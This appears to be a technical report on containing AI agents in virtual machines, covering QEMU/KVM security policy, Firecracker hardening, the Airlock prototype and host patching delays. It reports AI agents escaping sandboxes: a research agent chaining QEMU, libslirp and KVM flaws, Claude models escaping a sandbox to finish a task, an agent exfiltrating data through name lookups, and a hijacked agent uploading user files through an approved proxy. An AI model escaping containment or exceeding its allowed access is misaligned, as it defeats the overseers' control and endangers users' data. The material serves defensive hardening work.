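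Under the policy in QEMU's *Security*, the developers treat the guest as potentially malicious, and handle harmful flaws it can trigger as security bugs, only if the virtual machine uses a hardware accelerator such as KVM and one of a short list of machine types. For ordinary PCs, the list includes `pc`, `q35` and `microvm`. Anyone who runs QEMU as a pure emulator, without an accelerator, gets no security guarantee.

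Maydell (2025) explains in *docs/system/security* why the project draws such a line. Much of QEMU's code is old and was written without malicious guests in mind, and the project lacks the resources to audit and defend all of it. Maydell added the list of machine types in October 2025 so that developers could use KVM to speed up other machines without promising to secure them.

QEMU is therefore supposed to contain a normal QEMU/KVM guest on a PC. The status of libslirp is less clear. QEMU marks machine types, accelerators and devices as "secure" if they are meant to provide a security boundary, but it has not yet extended these labels to backends, the host-side components behind the devices. The policy does not name libslirp. The critics are right that QEMU has not declared it safe, but a user who read the policy would not learn that it was unsafe either. By default, QEMU accepts components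 without the label and gives no warning. An administrator can change this by setting the `insecure-input` option to `reject`.

The flaw count gives the critics some support. Across its three attempts, the agent used seven flaws: three in libslirp, three in KVM and only one in QEMU itself. Replacing libslirp would have stopped the second attempt and removed a step from the third. But the KVM flaws are a much bigger problem for virtual machines, because Firecracker also depends on KVM, while libslirp is a replaceable networking library.

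The way projects grade their bugs is also a weakness. QEMU's developers treat many faults as routine if they have a low impact or let a guest administrator disrupt only that guest. This is reasonable for a small team, which would otherwise get more reports than it could handle. But an attacker can combine several flaws that look minor separately, and the agent did this twice. In the second attempt, it paired a publicly listed libslirp flaw with one that the developers had fixed without marking it as a security problem. In the third, it used the KVM flaw that Debian had missed for the same reason.

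The flaws are finite, but that matters only if developers can find them faster than they write new ones. One way to check would be to repeat Dinaburg's test every few months on a fully updated host and see whether escapes take longer. Until someone does, the evidence somewhat favours Dinaburg's view. Januscape went unnoticed for 16 years, the agent found several new flaws in hours, and PwnEscape followed within two months. That is a good reason not to make an ordinary virtual machine the only barrier around an agent that may try to escape. Virtual machines still help, because each of these escapes took specialised work that an agent running directly on a laptop would not need to do.

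Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* takes the pessimistic argument further. Edera blames emulated devices and the KVM interface that every guest on a host shares, and says Firecracker reduces device emulation but still relies on KVM. Edera sells a rival hypervisor that uses neither by default, so it benefits if readers agree. It also discloses that Trail of Bits audited its product and found no high-priority problems.

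Edera's point about the shared kernel is sound, and PwnEscape later strengthened it. Edera's explanation of the escapes is less convincing. It blames C code that reads guest input, because C makes memory errors easy, and promotes Edera's own rewrite of one such component in a safer language. But the KVM flaws in the final escape were mistakes in how the kernel tracks a guest's memory mappings, so rewriting the virtual devices would not have removed them.

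Edera also ran the SandboxEscapeBench scenarios against its own product, and its *Container Escape Benchmark* reports no escapes from a "properly configured" deployment. The condition matters because nearly half of the benchmark is bad configurations. An independent test that let an agent search Edera's hypervisor for new flaws, as Dinaburg's did with QEMU and KVM, would be much better evidence.

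### Operators who report no hypervisor failure

Reports from companies that run agents every day are more reassuring. *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, from the security company CrowdStrike, states that none of the company's offensive agents, which practise finding and exploiting flaws, has ever escaped its intended sandbox. This is stronger evidence than a clean record from agents that write marketing copy, because CrowdStrike's agents have skills relevant to escaping and the company deliberately probes for containment failures.

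The virtual machine is only one of seven layers in CrowdStrike's design, and some layers may be inactive in a given experiment. A record of no escapes from the whole arrangement therefore cannot show how well the virtual machine would do alone. CrowdStrike also does not report the number of runs, which is needed to estimate how high the escape rate could be. If 300 independent attempts produce no escape, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of attempts. A 1% rate would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Even that limit applies only to similar agents trying equally hard, so it may no longer hold when a better model comes out.

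Anthropic reported in its account of containing Claude that the hypervisors, gVisor and system-call filters across its products had been dependable. This is little evidence about QEMU and KVM, because its desktop product, Claude Cowork, uses hypervisors from Apple and Microsoft. However, Anthropic also wrote in the same account that Claude models had "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task, without specifying what kind of sandbox.

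A long record without escapes also doesn't rule out a serious flaw. Before July 2026, a cloud company could have run KVM for a decade without a known escape, even though the Januscape flaw was in its kernel the whole time. Such a record is better evidence of which component tends to fail first. At Anthropic, that was a proxy its own engineers had written to control where the agent could send data. The agent followed an attacker's instructions and uploaded a user's files through an address the proxy approved, without any breach of the virtual machine.

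## Making the virtual machine smaller: devices, microVMs and separate hardware

Each virtual device adds to the host's attack surface, so the simplest way to strengthen a virtual machine is to remove devices. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that QEMU can emulate more than 40 devices. A coding agent needs little more than a disk and a way to reach its model.

### Stripping a desktop virtual machine

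A developer might install a desktop virtualization product, accept its defaults and give the new virtual machine to a coding agent that fixes bugs in a web application. The agent doesn't need the sound card, USB controller or floppy drive, each of which relies on code running on the host. Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* lists past QEMU flaws in the floppy controller (2015), a USB controller (2020) and an emulated network card (2021). The guest can send commands to the floppy controller even if no one uses floppy disks. Of the three devices, the developer might want to keep only the USB controller, to test the application on a real phone.

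Turning off the shared clipboard and the guest tools is a small nuisance, because the developer has to copy files with a command and the window stops resizing automatically. But with them off, the guest can't send messages to the host service behind those tools, and it doesn't receive passwords copied on the host.

Without a display, the virtual machine has to be operated through a terminal, but the agent can still run a browser without a window and save screenshots as files. An agent that has to click through a desktop program can often use a virtual screen that exists only inside the guest. Either way, the host no longer processes the guest's graphics, so flaws like the one Trail of Bits' agent found in QEMU's display code no longer apply.

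Without a graphics processor, the agent cannot train models, run large ones locally or render 3D scenes at a useful speed. An agent that calls a provider's model over the internet rarely needs to do any of this, and removing the graphics processor puts the host's large graphics drivers out of the agent's reach.

Turning off nested virtualization removes the KVM code that attackers could use in Januscape and in the 2021 breakout, but the agent can then no longer run phone emulators or its own virtual machines. Some businesses need nested virtualization. The training site that offers iximiuz Labs' *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer* turned it off after a series of serious flaws in KVM and the Linux kernel, and had to suspend the course, which requires the feature.

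People are most reluctant to give up the shared folder. Agache and colleagues left folder sharing out of Firecracker because file systems are large and complicated, and gave the guest a plain virtual disk instead. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), an open-source tool that runs each agent job in its own microVM, also works without a shared folder. It copies the project onto a read-only disk, leaving out the version history and any files that usually hold credentials, and puts an empty writable layer on top. When the job ends, it collects the changes from that layer as a patch (a list of edits). A program on the host checks the patch and applies it file by file, asking for explicit consent before changing sensitive files.

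The developer can no longer watch the edits appear live. The host also still has to parse the patch, which the guest wrote, so even a small replacement for a shared folder needs testing with malformed data. Ghosh fed large amounts of such data to the patch parser and the tool's other input-handling code and found nine problems, all since fixed.

Finally, the virtual machine can do without a virtual network card. Anthropic describes one with no outside network interface, which communicates only through vsock, a direct channel between guest and host. A proxy on the host makes the agent's connections for it. Removing the card also removes the host code that forwards the guest's packets, and it stops the guest from looking up internet names itself. Such lookups can carry data out, and Ghosh cites an OpenAI report from September about an agent in training that reached an outside chatbot this way.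 The drawback is that some software ignores proxy settings and fails to connect. Anthropic gives the example of the built-in `fetch()` function in Node.js, a common way to run JavaScript on servers, which ignores them by default.

The developer has to make all these changes on the host. Switching a device off inside the guest leaves the host code in place, and an agent that controls the guest can switch the device on again. Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* warns that code in the guest can reactivate the serial console, a simple text channel, even after a startup option has disabled it in the guest's kernel.

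The guest in this smaller virtual machine can still send input to KVM, the virtual disk, the vsock device and a few basic chips. The ITScape flaw was in KVM, so it would still have exposed such a machine on an Arm processor. Removing devices protects only against flaws in those devices, so an administrator still has to patch the rest.

### Firecracker

Amazon's engineers wrote Firecracker, a new VMM with very few devices, instead of removing devices from QEMU. They kept KVM underneath. They started from crosvm, which Google wrote for Chrome OS, and deleted code including its USB, graphics and folder-sharing support. Agache and colleagues describe a version that gave the guest a network card, disks, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller. That version had about 50,000 lines of code, against more than 1.4 million in QEMU. These figures slightly overstate how much smaller Firecracker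 is, because KVM adds another 120,000 lines to both, and Firecracker leaves jobs such as scheduling to the host's kernel.

The team wrote Firecracker in Rust, whose compiler rejects most of the memory errors allowed by C, the main language of QEMU. Rust permits exceptions in sections marked "unsafe", and a VMM needs some of these sections because it works directly with the guest's memory.

Each virtual machine gets its own Firecracker process. The jailer removes that process's privileges before the guest starts and gives it a private directory with little more than the Firecracker program and the guest's disk image. In the 2020 design, it also limited the process to 24 system calls, compared with up to 270 that QEMU can require, and to 30 device-control requests, most of which KVM needs. An attacker who takes over a jailed Firecracker process can therefore do very little and usually needs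 another flaw, in the host's kernel, to go further.

Firecracker starts a guest in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory to what the guest uses, so it is practical to give every job a new virtual machine. But it has no screen or sound, and Windows would not start on it without significant changes. It therefore suits an agent that builds and tests Linux server software, but not one that has to operate Excel.

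The production guide lists settings that the operator has to apply to the host:

- Run every microVM under the jailer, each with its own unprivileged user account, so that an attacker who breaks out of one jail cannot touch the others' files.
- Turn off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two guests run on one processor core at the same time and can leak data between them. This costs some computing capacity.
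- Turn off same-page merging, which saves memory by storing identical pages only once. A guest can use timing to work out whether a neighbour holds a particular page.
- Turn off swap, so that the contents of a guest's memory don't end up on a disk.
- Check that the processor mitigations are on, and use error-correcting memory that resists Rowhammer, an attack that changes stored data by repeatedly accessing nearby memory.
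- Limit the space for logs and serial output, because the guest can influence how much the host writes.

Agache and colleagues consider the side-channel settings necessary in a public cloud, but accept that others may skip some for speed. Several of these settings matter mainly when guests share a host. The jailer is worth using everywhere, but people leave it out even in security projects. The PwnEscape demonstration ran Firecracker without it, and so does the current version of Tracekit Box, as Ghosh acknowledges.

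The jailer itself has also had a flaw. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) reported in January that a user could sometimes exploit the jailer to overwrite any file on the host. Versions 1.13.2 and 1.14.1 fixed the problem. Anyone who could not update could block the attack by restricting the jailer's folder to trusted users, as Amazon's own services already did. The attack seems to require access to that folder, which an agent inside a guest should not have.

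A flaw disclosed in April is more relevant to agents because an attacker could use it from inside the guest. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a mistake in Firecracker's PCI support, an optional way to connect virtual devices. The mistake let an attacker with root access in the guest write outside the intended memory. The attacker could crash the VMM and, under extra conditions such as a custom guest kernel, might have been able to run code on the host. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10 for severity.

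The flaw did not affect operators who had never turned PCI on. In 2020, Agache and colleagues listed PCI among the features Firecracker deliberately omitted, so the flaw came in with a feature added later. Amazon warns that turning PCI off may slow disks and networking. This will hardly affect most agents, so operators should leave PCI off on agent hosts.

Anthropic found this flaw, and Edera takes it as evidence that small VMMs no longer offer enough protection. An AI model can search 50,000 lines of code in hours, so Edera expects attackers to find flaws in any VMM faster than its developers can fix them. But in this case the fix was ready before the flaw became public, and Firecracker's developers can also use AI to search their whole program before each release. A small program still gives attackers fewer places to look, and Firecracker withstood Trail of Bits' agent when QEMU did not.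 Edera's table of isolation products gives the only A to its own product, which uses the Xen hypervisor, and a B+ to Firecracker, though Edera admits that Xen also has a history of vulnerabilities.

MicroVMs also run on ordinary desktops. Fedora Magazine published instructions for running Claude Code in one with Podman, a container tool. The setup mounts the developer's project folder in the guest and keeps the agent's login there between sessions, so a hijacked agent can change the project or steal the login without attacking the microVM. The article warns that a microVM isn't completely secure and recommends a full virtual machine, or one in the cloud, for dangerous software. Moving to the cloud is good advice because it takes the agent off the desktop. A full virtual machine on the same desktop may well be less secure than the microVM, since it usually has more devices until someone removes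 them.

### Which agents can share a host

A smaller VMM makes an escape harder, but an attacker who reaches the host's kernel still controls every guest on that machine. Processor leaks can expose one guest's data to another without any escape, and replacing the VMM does little to stop them. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* notes that KVM provides the Spectre defences that run when a guest returns control to the host.

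Agents should therefore share a physical host only if their owner would accept each of them having all the others' access. Suppose a company runs a support agent that reads messages from strangers and a deployment agent that holds keys to its production servers. Even if the same team owns both, putting them on one host makes a malicious support message a possible first step towards production. Twenty copies of the support agent that handle the same customers' data can share a machine without much added risk.

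Amazon does mix customers on the same server in its Lambda service. Each server runs hundreds or thousands of microVMs, and the economics depend on this sharing because Amazon can sell an idle guest's processor time to another guest. This works best when the guests are busy at different times. Agache and colleagues note that several jobs from the same application, and to some extent from the same customer or industry, behave like a single job. A company whose agents all start work when its staff arrive would therefore save less by sharing. It probably also lacks the engineers Amazon has to keep the host settings right.

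Giving every agent its own server would still be wasteful. In tests by Abdollahi and colleagues, calls to the model took up more than 70% of an agent's working time and left its machine mostly idle. Agents can instead share servers, grouped by owner and by how far the owner trusts them. This keeps most of the saving without exposing production keys to an agent that reads the support inbox.

### When a separate machine is worth it

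A separate physical machine is worth its cost for agents that look for security flaws, because they could use the same skills against their host. It also makes sense for agents that constantly run strangers' code, and for any agent that would otherwise have to share a server with something critical, such as the company's identity system. An agent that drafts memos for a person to read doesn't need one.

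The machine can be modest if the model runs elsewhere. The larger burden is usually patching and monitoring another computer. Firecracker needs KVM, so running it inside an ordinary rented virtual machine requires nested virtualization, which an agent host should avoid. Lambda runs its microVMs directly on whole physical servers, and a company that wants microVMs in the cloud may have to rent such a server.

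Separate hardware protects the developer's laptop from virtual machine escapes and processor leaks, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do over the network. Suppose the developer buys a small PC for the agent, connects it to the same office network and copies over the same cloud key. An attacker who hijacks the agent no longer gets the files and saved logins on the laptop. But the attacker can still use the cloud key and reach the company's file server and internal websites, all without an escape or a processor leak. If the PC also holds a key for logging in to the laptop, the attacker can get into the laptop as well.

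The virtual machine also has to protect whatever runs beside it on the host. Tracekit Box keeps real keys out of the agent's virtual machine and has a program on the host add them to approved requests. An agent that escapes to that host could take the keys and interfere with the software that decides what the agent may do. Ghosh's design treats the host as trusted, so it offers no defence once an agent has escaped.

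### Airlock: policy in a second virtual machine

Airlock, which researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft presented in November 2026, addresses that gap. It keeps the keys, logs and policy in a second confidential virtual machine, out of reach of both the agent's guest and the host.

The agent's machine has only two working connections to the outside, one for network traffic and one for files, and the Airlock machine serves both. When the agent opens a web connection, a small program on its machine passes the request to the Airlock machine through memory that only the two machines share. The Airlock machine checks the request against the policy, opens the connection itself and replaces the agent's fake credentials with real ones. An agent that takes over its machine's kernel can bypass the small program, but it still cannot reach a network card or disk directly. The firmware also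 stops it from sharing memory with the host.

The Airlock machine logs the agent's connections and file operations, summarising the reads and writes on each open file in one entry. It links the entries cryptographically so that later changes can be detected, and copies them to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never alters old ones. A new encrypted web connection must wait until the ledger has stored its record. If an attacker later takes over the Airlock machine as well, the earlier log survives, except perhaps for the last few seconds of file operations, unencrypted web requests and name lookups.

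Abdollahi and colleagues base these protections on trust in the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock machine, including a complete Linux kernel. They also rely on the user to write a sensible policy. The design does not guarantee protection against physical attacks, attempts to shut the system down, or some hidden channels. For example, an agent working with a compromised host could signal to it through the timing of its requests. Trusting the hardware is also a real risk, because recent attacks on AMD's confidential virtual machines broke protections of this general kind.

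The Airlock machine also becomes the most valuable target. It holds the credentials, and it runs a file server that accepts names and paths from the agent's guest, which is the kind of interface that Firecracker's designers avoided. The team wrote the server in Rust and made it refuse paths outside the exported folder. A serious flaw could still give the agent the credentials and control over the policy that restricts it. Airlock improves on the usual arrangement, in which such a flaw would expose the host, but the file server will need as much scrutiny as a VMM.

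The measured overhead is moderate. The baseline was the same agent software inside a single confidential virtual machine, so the figures exclude any overhead from confidential computing itself.

- Network traffic. Socket throughput was 51–70% lower, at 4.1 to 13.5 gigabits per second. Even the slowest result is more than the test board's 2.5-gigabit network port can carry.
- Files. Most operations stayed within 14% of the baseline. Throughput fell by 35% for small writes that had to reach the disk before the program could continue.
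- Whole tasks. The team ran 12 tasks six times each with OpenClaw. The average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or about 7%.
- Logging. The ledger added 259 milliseconds to each new encrypted connection and brought the average task to 95 seconds.

These speeds are estimates. No commercial processor with the Arm security feature that Airlock depends on was available at the time, so the team imitated the feature in software on a Radxa development board. Nobody has yet shown that the protection holds on real hardware, and the team measured only speed, not whether an agent could break out. Intel and AMD already offer confidential virtual machines, but Abdollahi and colleagues leave versions of Airlock for them to future work and expect the AMD version to be harder.

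Airlock is not ready for production, but a company can use its main idea now by keeping the agent's policy, keys and logs on a different physical machine from the agent. This setup lacks Airlock's hardware guarantees, but an agent that escapes to its host would still have to break into another computer to change the policy.

The table compares four ways to run an agent, assuming that the software is up to date.

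| Configuration | What it resists | Work it still permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desktop virtual machine with default features | Attacks that call the host's kernel directly, and accidents outside any shared folder | Almost anything, including desktop programs and Windows |
| QEMU virtual machine without display, clipboard, shared folder, GPU or nested virtualization | Flaws in the removed features, and theft through the clipboard or folder | Coding, testing and browsing without a window, on Linux or Windows |
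| Jailed microVM on its own physical machine | Most device flaws, and attacks on other owners' guests through the host or processor | Linux work through a terminal, with no Windows or GPU |
| Agent and policy in two confidential virtual machines (Airlock, a prototype) | Changes to policy and logs, or direct theft of keys, by an agent that controls its guest or by a hostile host | Ordinary Linux agent tasks, with slower bulk transfers and forced disk writes |

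## Patching the host, the hypervisor and the agent software

All four of those configurations assume up-to-date software, which is hard to maintain because an agent host combines software from many suppliers and a fix does nothing until the repaired code is running. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a design in which each employee's agent runs in a company-managed virtual machine. It treats patching, approved machine images and the ability to rebuild as a baseline that a company needs before adding agent-specific controls.

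### What needs updating

A Linux distribution, such as Debian or Ubuntu, collects software from many projects and delivers it as packages. Most fixes for an agent host therefore pass through the project that wrote the code, known as upstream, and then through the distribution.

| Layer | Who publishes the fix | What puts it into effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware and microcode (updatable instructions inside the processor) | The processor or server maker; distributions also package microcode | A reboot |
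| Host kernel, including KVM | The Linux developers, then the distribution | A reboot |
| VMM and its libraries, such as QEMU and libslirp | Each project, then the distribution | Stopping and restarting every virtual machine |
| Container runtime | Its maker or the distribution | Restarting the runtime, and often replacing the containers |
| The guest's own system | The distribution | A new image, and new guests made from it |
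| Agent software and plugins | The maker, often through a public package registry | Restarting the agent |
| Proxies and package mirrors | Their projects, or the company itself if it wrote them | A restart, during which agents lose their connection |

Owners can easily leave a running VMM unpatched after an update. Ubuntu's *USN-8550-1* (2026), the notice for a libslirp flaw, states that a standard system update will generally make all the necessary changes, and it doesn't tell users to reboot. But a QEMU process that started before the update keeps the old library in memory. Rebooting the guest usually doesn't help, because the same QEMU process keeps running. The owner has to shut the virtual machine down completely and start it again. Owners who create a new virtual machine for every job get the new library automatically.

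A package mirror (a company's own copy of a public software store) and the update program both deliver patches for other software and need patching themselves. The Ubuntu blog that carried Arnold's notice about Januscape later announced fixes for a flaw in APT, the tool that installs Ubuntu's updates.

### From a public fix to a running host

Januscape, the 16-year-old KVM flaw, is a good case to follow because most of the dates are public. According to trackr.live, a small security blog, the Linux developers added the fix to the main version of the kernel on 19 June 2026, after which anyone could read it.

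| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the fix became public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The fix enters the main kernel | 0 |
| 4 July | The flaw gets a public CVE entry; stable kernels and Debian 13 get the fix | 15 |
| 6 July | Public disclosure, with code that crashes a host | 17 |
| 18 July | Debian 12 gets the fix | 29 |
| 12 August | Ubuntu 24.04 gets the fix | 54 |

There was no public CVE entry for the first 15 days. A CVE number is the standard identifier for a known flaw, and many companies' scanners and patching rules depend on it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026) gives 4 July as the publication date. Until then, the fix was just one of many kernel changes. Some fixes never get a CVE number, including the fix for one of the libslirp flaws that Trail of Bits' agent exploited. Without a number, a distribution may have no reason to hurry.

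Developers sometimes avoid this gap by keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready. Solar Designer (2026) administers a private mailing list that gives distributions advance warning, and describes in the message *Re* how this worked for another KVM flaw. Two Amazon engineers had found the flaw, and it stayed on the list from 10 to 29 March, longer than the 14 days normally allowed. Secrecy gives distributions time to prepare their packages, but it leaves every user unprotected for longer against anyone who already knows about the flaw.

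The next delay comes from backporting. A distribution usually keeps each release on an older version of the kernel and copies individual fixes into it, so that nothing else changes. Debian 13 did this almost at once. Debian's *Accepted linux 6.12.95-1 (source) into proposed-updates* (2026) shows the fixed package on the evening of 4 July. Debian 12 took two weeks longer. CERT-FR (2026), the French government's incident response team, dates the Debian 12 fix to 18 July. Regular support for Debian 12 ended on 12 July and a separate long-term team took over, as Debian's *Security support for Bookworm handed over to the LTS team* (2026) announced. The handover may have slowed the fix, though nothing published proves it.

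Ubuntu was slower still. An engineer proposed the change on 10 July, and Bader (2026), in *APPLIED[N/J]/Cmnt*, confirmed a week later that it was in the source code for 24.04 and 22.04. Ubuntu's *USN-8630-1* (2026), the notice for 24.04's new kernel, came out 26 days after that confirmation, and a companion notice lists the Januscape number. The fix didn't fit the kernels in 22.04 and 18.04, so the engineers adapted it with AI help. The whole test plan was "Boot tested", although the same message listed corrupted guest memory mappings and crashes as possible results of a mistake. An administrator should therefore run some real guests on one updated host before updating the others.

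Distributions can also decide that a fix isn't worth the work. The libslirp flaw described in OSV's *CVE-2026-9539* (2026) became public on 24 June with a medium severity score of 6.5. Ubuntu fixed it on 15 July, including in 24.04, which has the same library version (4.7.0) as Debian 12. But Debian's *CVE-2026-9539* still lists Debian 12 as vulnerable, with the fix "postponed" because the problem is minor. That judgement is reasonable for the flaw alone, which lets an attacker read memory but not change it, but Trail of Bits' agent combined it with another flaw to do both. The attacker also needs high privileges in the guest, which many agents have.

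Trail of Bits concludes that a rapidly updated distribution is now a requirement. This is good advice for an agent host. Debian 13 fixed Januscape more than five weeks before Ubuntu 24.04 did, and Ubuntu 24.04 was ahead of Debian 12 in patching libslirp. But a newer release isn't always better protected. For another KVM flaw, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-63940* (2026) showed 26.04 as fixed on 5 August and both 24.04 and 22.04 as vulnerable, while 20.04 and 18.04 had never been affected. An administrator has to check each important component separately.

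Version numbers are a poor way to tell whether a kernel has been patched. Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) lists the safe upstream kernels, such as 6.12.95 and 6.18.38. Ubuntu's fixed kernel is 6.8.0-137, which belongs to none of the listed branches, because Ubuntu copied the fix into its own older kernel. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* sensibly recommends checking the vendor's own tracker.

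### Workarounds and reboots

When no fix is available, an administrator can sometimes disable the vulnerable feature instead. Cozystack makes a cloud platform that runs on Talos, a small Linux system for running Kubernetes. On the day Januscape became public, Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned that every Talos release was still vulnerable. Cozystack could offer only a workaround, which was to turn off nested virtualization.

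On many machines the workaround had no effect. Talos builds KVM into its kernel, so administrators can change the nested virtualization setting only through the kernel's startup options. On machines that boot in the usual modern way, those options are sealed inside a signed image, and Talos drops any that the administrator adds. An administrator who made the change without checking the live value would have wrongly thought the host was safe. That value is in `/sys/module/kvm_intel/parameters/nested` on Intel machines, with `kvm_amd` in the path for AMD, and it should read 0 or N.

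Workarounds also cause disruption. Arnold's instructions for Ubuntu begin with stopping every virtual machine, which is almost as disruptive as a reboot, so the workaround is most useful when the fix is still weeks away.

Once the fix arrives, someone has to install it and restart the machine. Companies often allow this only during a maintenance window, perhaps one night a month. According to Ubuntu's August notice, the new kernel also requires any third-party modules, such as some storage drivers, to be rebuilt. This normally happens automatically, but an administrator who has seen a server restart without access to its disks will be reluctant to install the update on a weekday.

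A host that has installed a new kernel but hasn't rebooted is still running the old one, even though its package list looks correct. Cozystack's upgrade instructions therefore end with a check of the running kernel's version, which `uname -r` shows on any Linux machine. They also recommend upgrading one machine at a time and waiting for storage to recover in between. Talos's makers test upgrades only between neighbouring releases, so a machine that has missed several releases needs several upgrades in a row, which delays an urgent update.

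Agent hosts should be easier to reboot than most servers. The scheduler can stop sending new jobs to a host, wait for the current ones to finish and restart the host while a second one takes the work. This doesn't work if agents run for weeks on one machine, which is a good reason to set a maximum job length.

### What a delay costs

A simple model helps to compare patching schedules. Suppose relevant fixes appear *r* times a year and each takes *w* days, on average, to reach the host. At any moment, the host has a known flaw open if some fix is public but isn't yet running. The average number of such fixes is *r* × *w* / 365. If fixes appear at random and independently of each other, the chance that there are none is exp(−*r* × *w* / 365). The share of time with at least one known flaw open is therefore:

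1 − exp(−*r* × *w* / 365)

| Relevant fixes a year | 2 days | 7 days | 24 days | 54 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 3% | 11% | 33% | 59% |
| 20 | 10% | 32% | 73% | 95% |

These figures are illustrative. The rates of six and 20 are assumed, and 54 days is how long Ubuntu took to release its fix for Januscape, not counting the time until hosts were rebooted. A monthly maintenance window adds an average wait of 15 days. With six fixes a year, that wait alone leaves a known flaw open about a fifth of the time, even if the distribution ships every fix the same day. A weekly window reduces this to about 6%.

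In practice, fixes don't arrive independently. Januscape and CVE-2026-46113 are closely related flaws in the same part of KVM, and Debian's *CVE-2026-53359* explains that an earlier fix to this code had left a similar hole. For the same number of flaws per year, clustering reduces the share of time when at least one flaw is open, but more flaws are open at once, and agents can combine them.

The hardest number to estimate is *r*. Six a year looks low, because Debian lists six flaws numbered in 2026 for libslirp alone. But many fixes are irrelevant to a given host. CVE-2026-63940 concerns AMD's confidential virtual machines, which most agent hosts don't use. In an advertisement carried by tl;dr sec's *VMs won't contain Cyber-capable Agents, AWS AI Security Analyst, Decompilers vs LLMs*, the monitoring company Datadog reports that only 18% of findings labelled critical remained critical after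 it considered how the software was running. Datadog sells tools that make this distinction, but the distinction is sound, and administrators should count only the flaws that code in their guests can reach.

Another assumption in the model is that every fix eventually arrives. Debian lists five of those six libslirp flaws as open in Debian 12 and a different set of five as open in Debian 13. A host that uses Debian's packaged library therefore always has a known, unpatched flaw, however often its owner installs updates. Replacing libslirp with passt, or giving the guest no network card, would solve this better than updating more often.

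### How fast a public fix becomes dangerous

Attackers can compare the code before and after a fix to work out what the flaw was, which used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Trail of Bits' agent built and tried its own Januscape exploit within about an hour, when the only public code could crash a host but not take control of it. This was a serious attempt, but it also only froze the machine.

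The test covered one model and one flaw, and a fast exploit doesn't mean criminals are using it. UW–Madison knew of no attacks using Januscape the day after its disclosure. But building an exploit now takes little time compared with every delay in the table of dates, even Debian 13's 15 days. A monthly patching schedule made more sense when few attackers could build exploits.

Governments have started to shorten their patching deadlines. On 10 June 2026 CISA, the US cyber security agency, issued a binding order to federal agencies, BOD 26-04. CyberScoop reports that CISA acted partly because AI is changing how much time defenders have. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* explains that the order builds on one from 2021, which set deadlines for fixing flaws attackers were known to be using. According to Tenable, which sells vulnerability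 scanners, the new order has 16 tiers based on how exposed the system is, whether there is evidence of attacks, whether attackers can automate them, and how severe the effects are.

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency must fix it within three days. The agency must also investigate whether anyone has already broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines.

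Januscape would probably not have qualified for the three-day limit at first, since nobody had reported an attack. Waiting for a reported attack is too lenient for an agent host, because a hijacked agent is already inside the guest, where an attacker needs to be to use such a flaw. A company could reasonably apply the three-day limit to any flaw that a guest can use against its host, whether or not attacks are known. If no fix exists by then, it can apply a workaround or stop running jobs that handle strangers' content.

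### Agent software as a target

Agent software needs the same attention, because it holds the agent's access and changes quickly. In early 2026, the self-hosted agent program OpenClaw had a serious flaw, CVE-2026-25253. Its control page accepted a server address from a web link, connected to that server without asking the user, and sent it the user's access token. If a user clicked a malicious link, an attacker could take control of the agent and use it to run commands. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw.

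The attack crossed the boundary between the user's browser and OpenClaw's gateway, the central process that passes messages to the agent. It worked even when the gateway accepted connections only from the user's own computer, because the victim's browser made the connection. Many people had thought this restriction kept them safe. Others had left the gateway open to everyone. Internet scans in early 2026 found tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations reachable from outside, where attackers can try each new flaw directly.

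*Safer defaults for enterprise OpenClaw deployments* describes how UiPath, an automation company, limits the damage from such flaws. The company packages OpenClaw in a virtual machine, where the gateway runs under its own account, cannot access home directories and can write to only a few places. It also disables plugins and every messaging channel except the web app. The access token changes whenever the service restarts, which invalidates any stolen token.

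UiPath made one large exception by adding the gateway to the `docker` group so that it can start containers for the agent's tools. Members of that group can easily become root on the virtual machine. UiPath considers this a decent compromise because everything runs inside the virtual machine. That is true only as long as an attacker can't escape the virtual machine, so this weakness in the agent software makes it more important to patch KVM and QEMU promptly.

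Tools that check agents can be vulnerable too. Bruno Dias of the security company Checkmarx found that Snyk's Agent Scan, a scanner for agent setups, would run commands hidden in the configuration files it inspected. Snyk fixed this in version 0.5.0, according to tl;dr sec. Claude Code's startup flaws had a similar cause. An inventory of agent software should therefore include the agent and the scanners, plugins and editor extensions around it.

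### When it is safer to wait

Installing every update immediately is also risky, because attackers sometimes add malicious code to updates. In the `tj-actions/changed-files` incident, attackers took over a widely used component for automated software builds and pointed every release tag to malicious code. Companies that requested a specific release by its tag received the malicious version.

One defence is to pin each component to the fingerprint of its exact code, which an attacker cannot redirect to different code. According to tl;dr sec, the security company Semgrep did this across about 350 code repositories and kept finding pinned components that called unpinned ones. Pinning also blocks good updates, so someone has to update the pins when a fix comes out.

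UiPath instead waits before installing new releases. Its virtual machine installs OpenClaw through pnpm, a package manager that UiPath set to ignore any release less than a few days old. UiPath hopes that other people will find and report a malicious release in that time. This partly relies on others installing it first, though security companies also scan new packages without using them. A careful attacker can also write malicious code that stays inactive until the delay has passed.

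With six security fixes a year, a three-day hold would leave a known flaw open about 5% of the time. That is a small drawback compared with the protection the hold gives against a poisoned release, which reaches every host that installs it, while an open flaw harms only the hosts that someone attacks. A company can avoid even this drawback by holding only routine releases and letting security fixes through after confirming that the project itself announced them. A blanket hold would have left CVE-2026-25253 open for several extra days after the fix came out.

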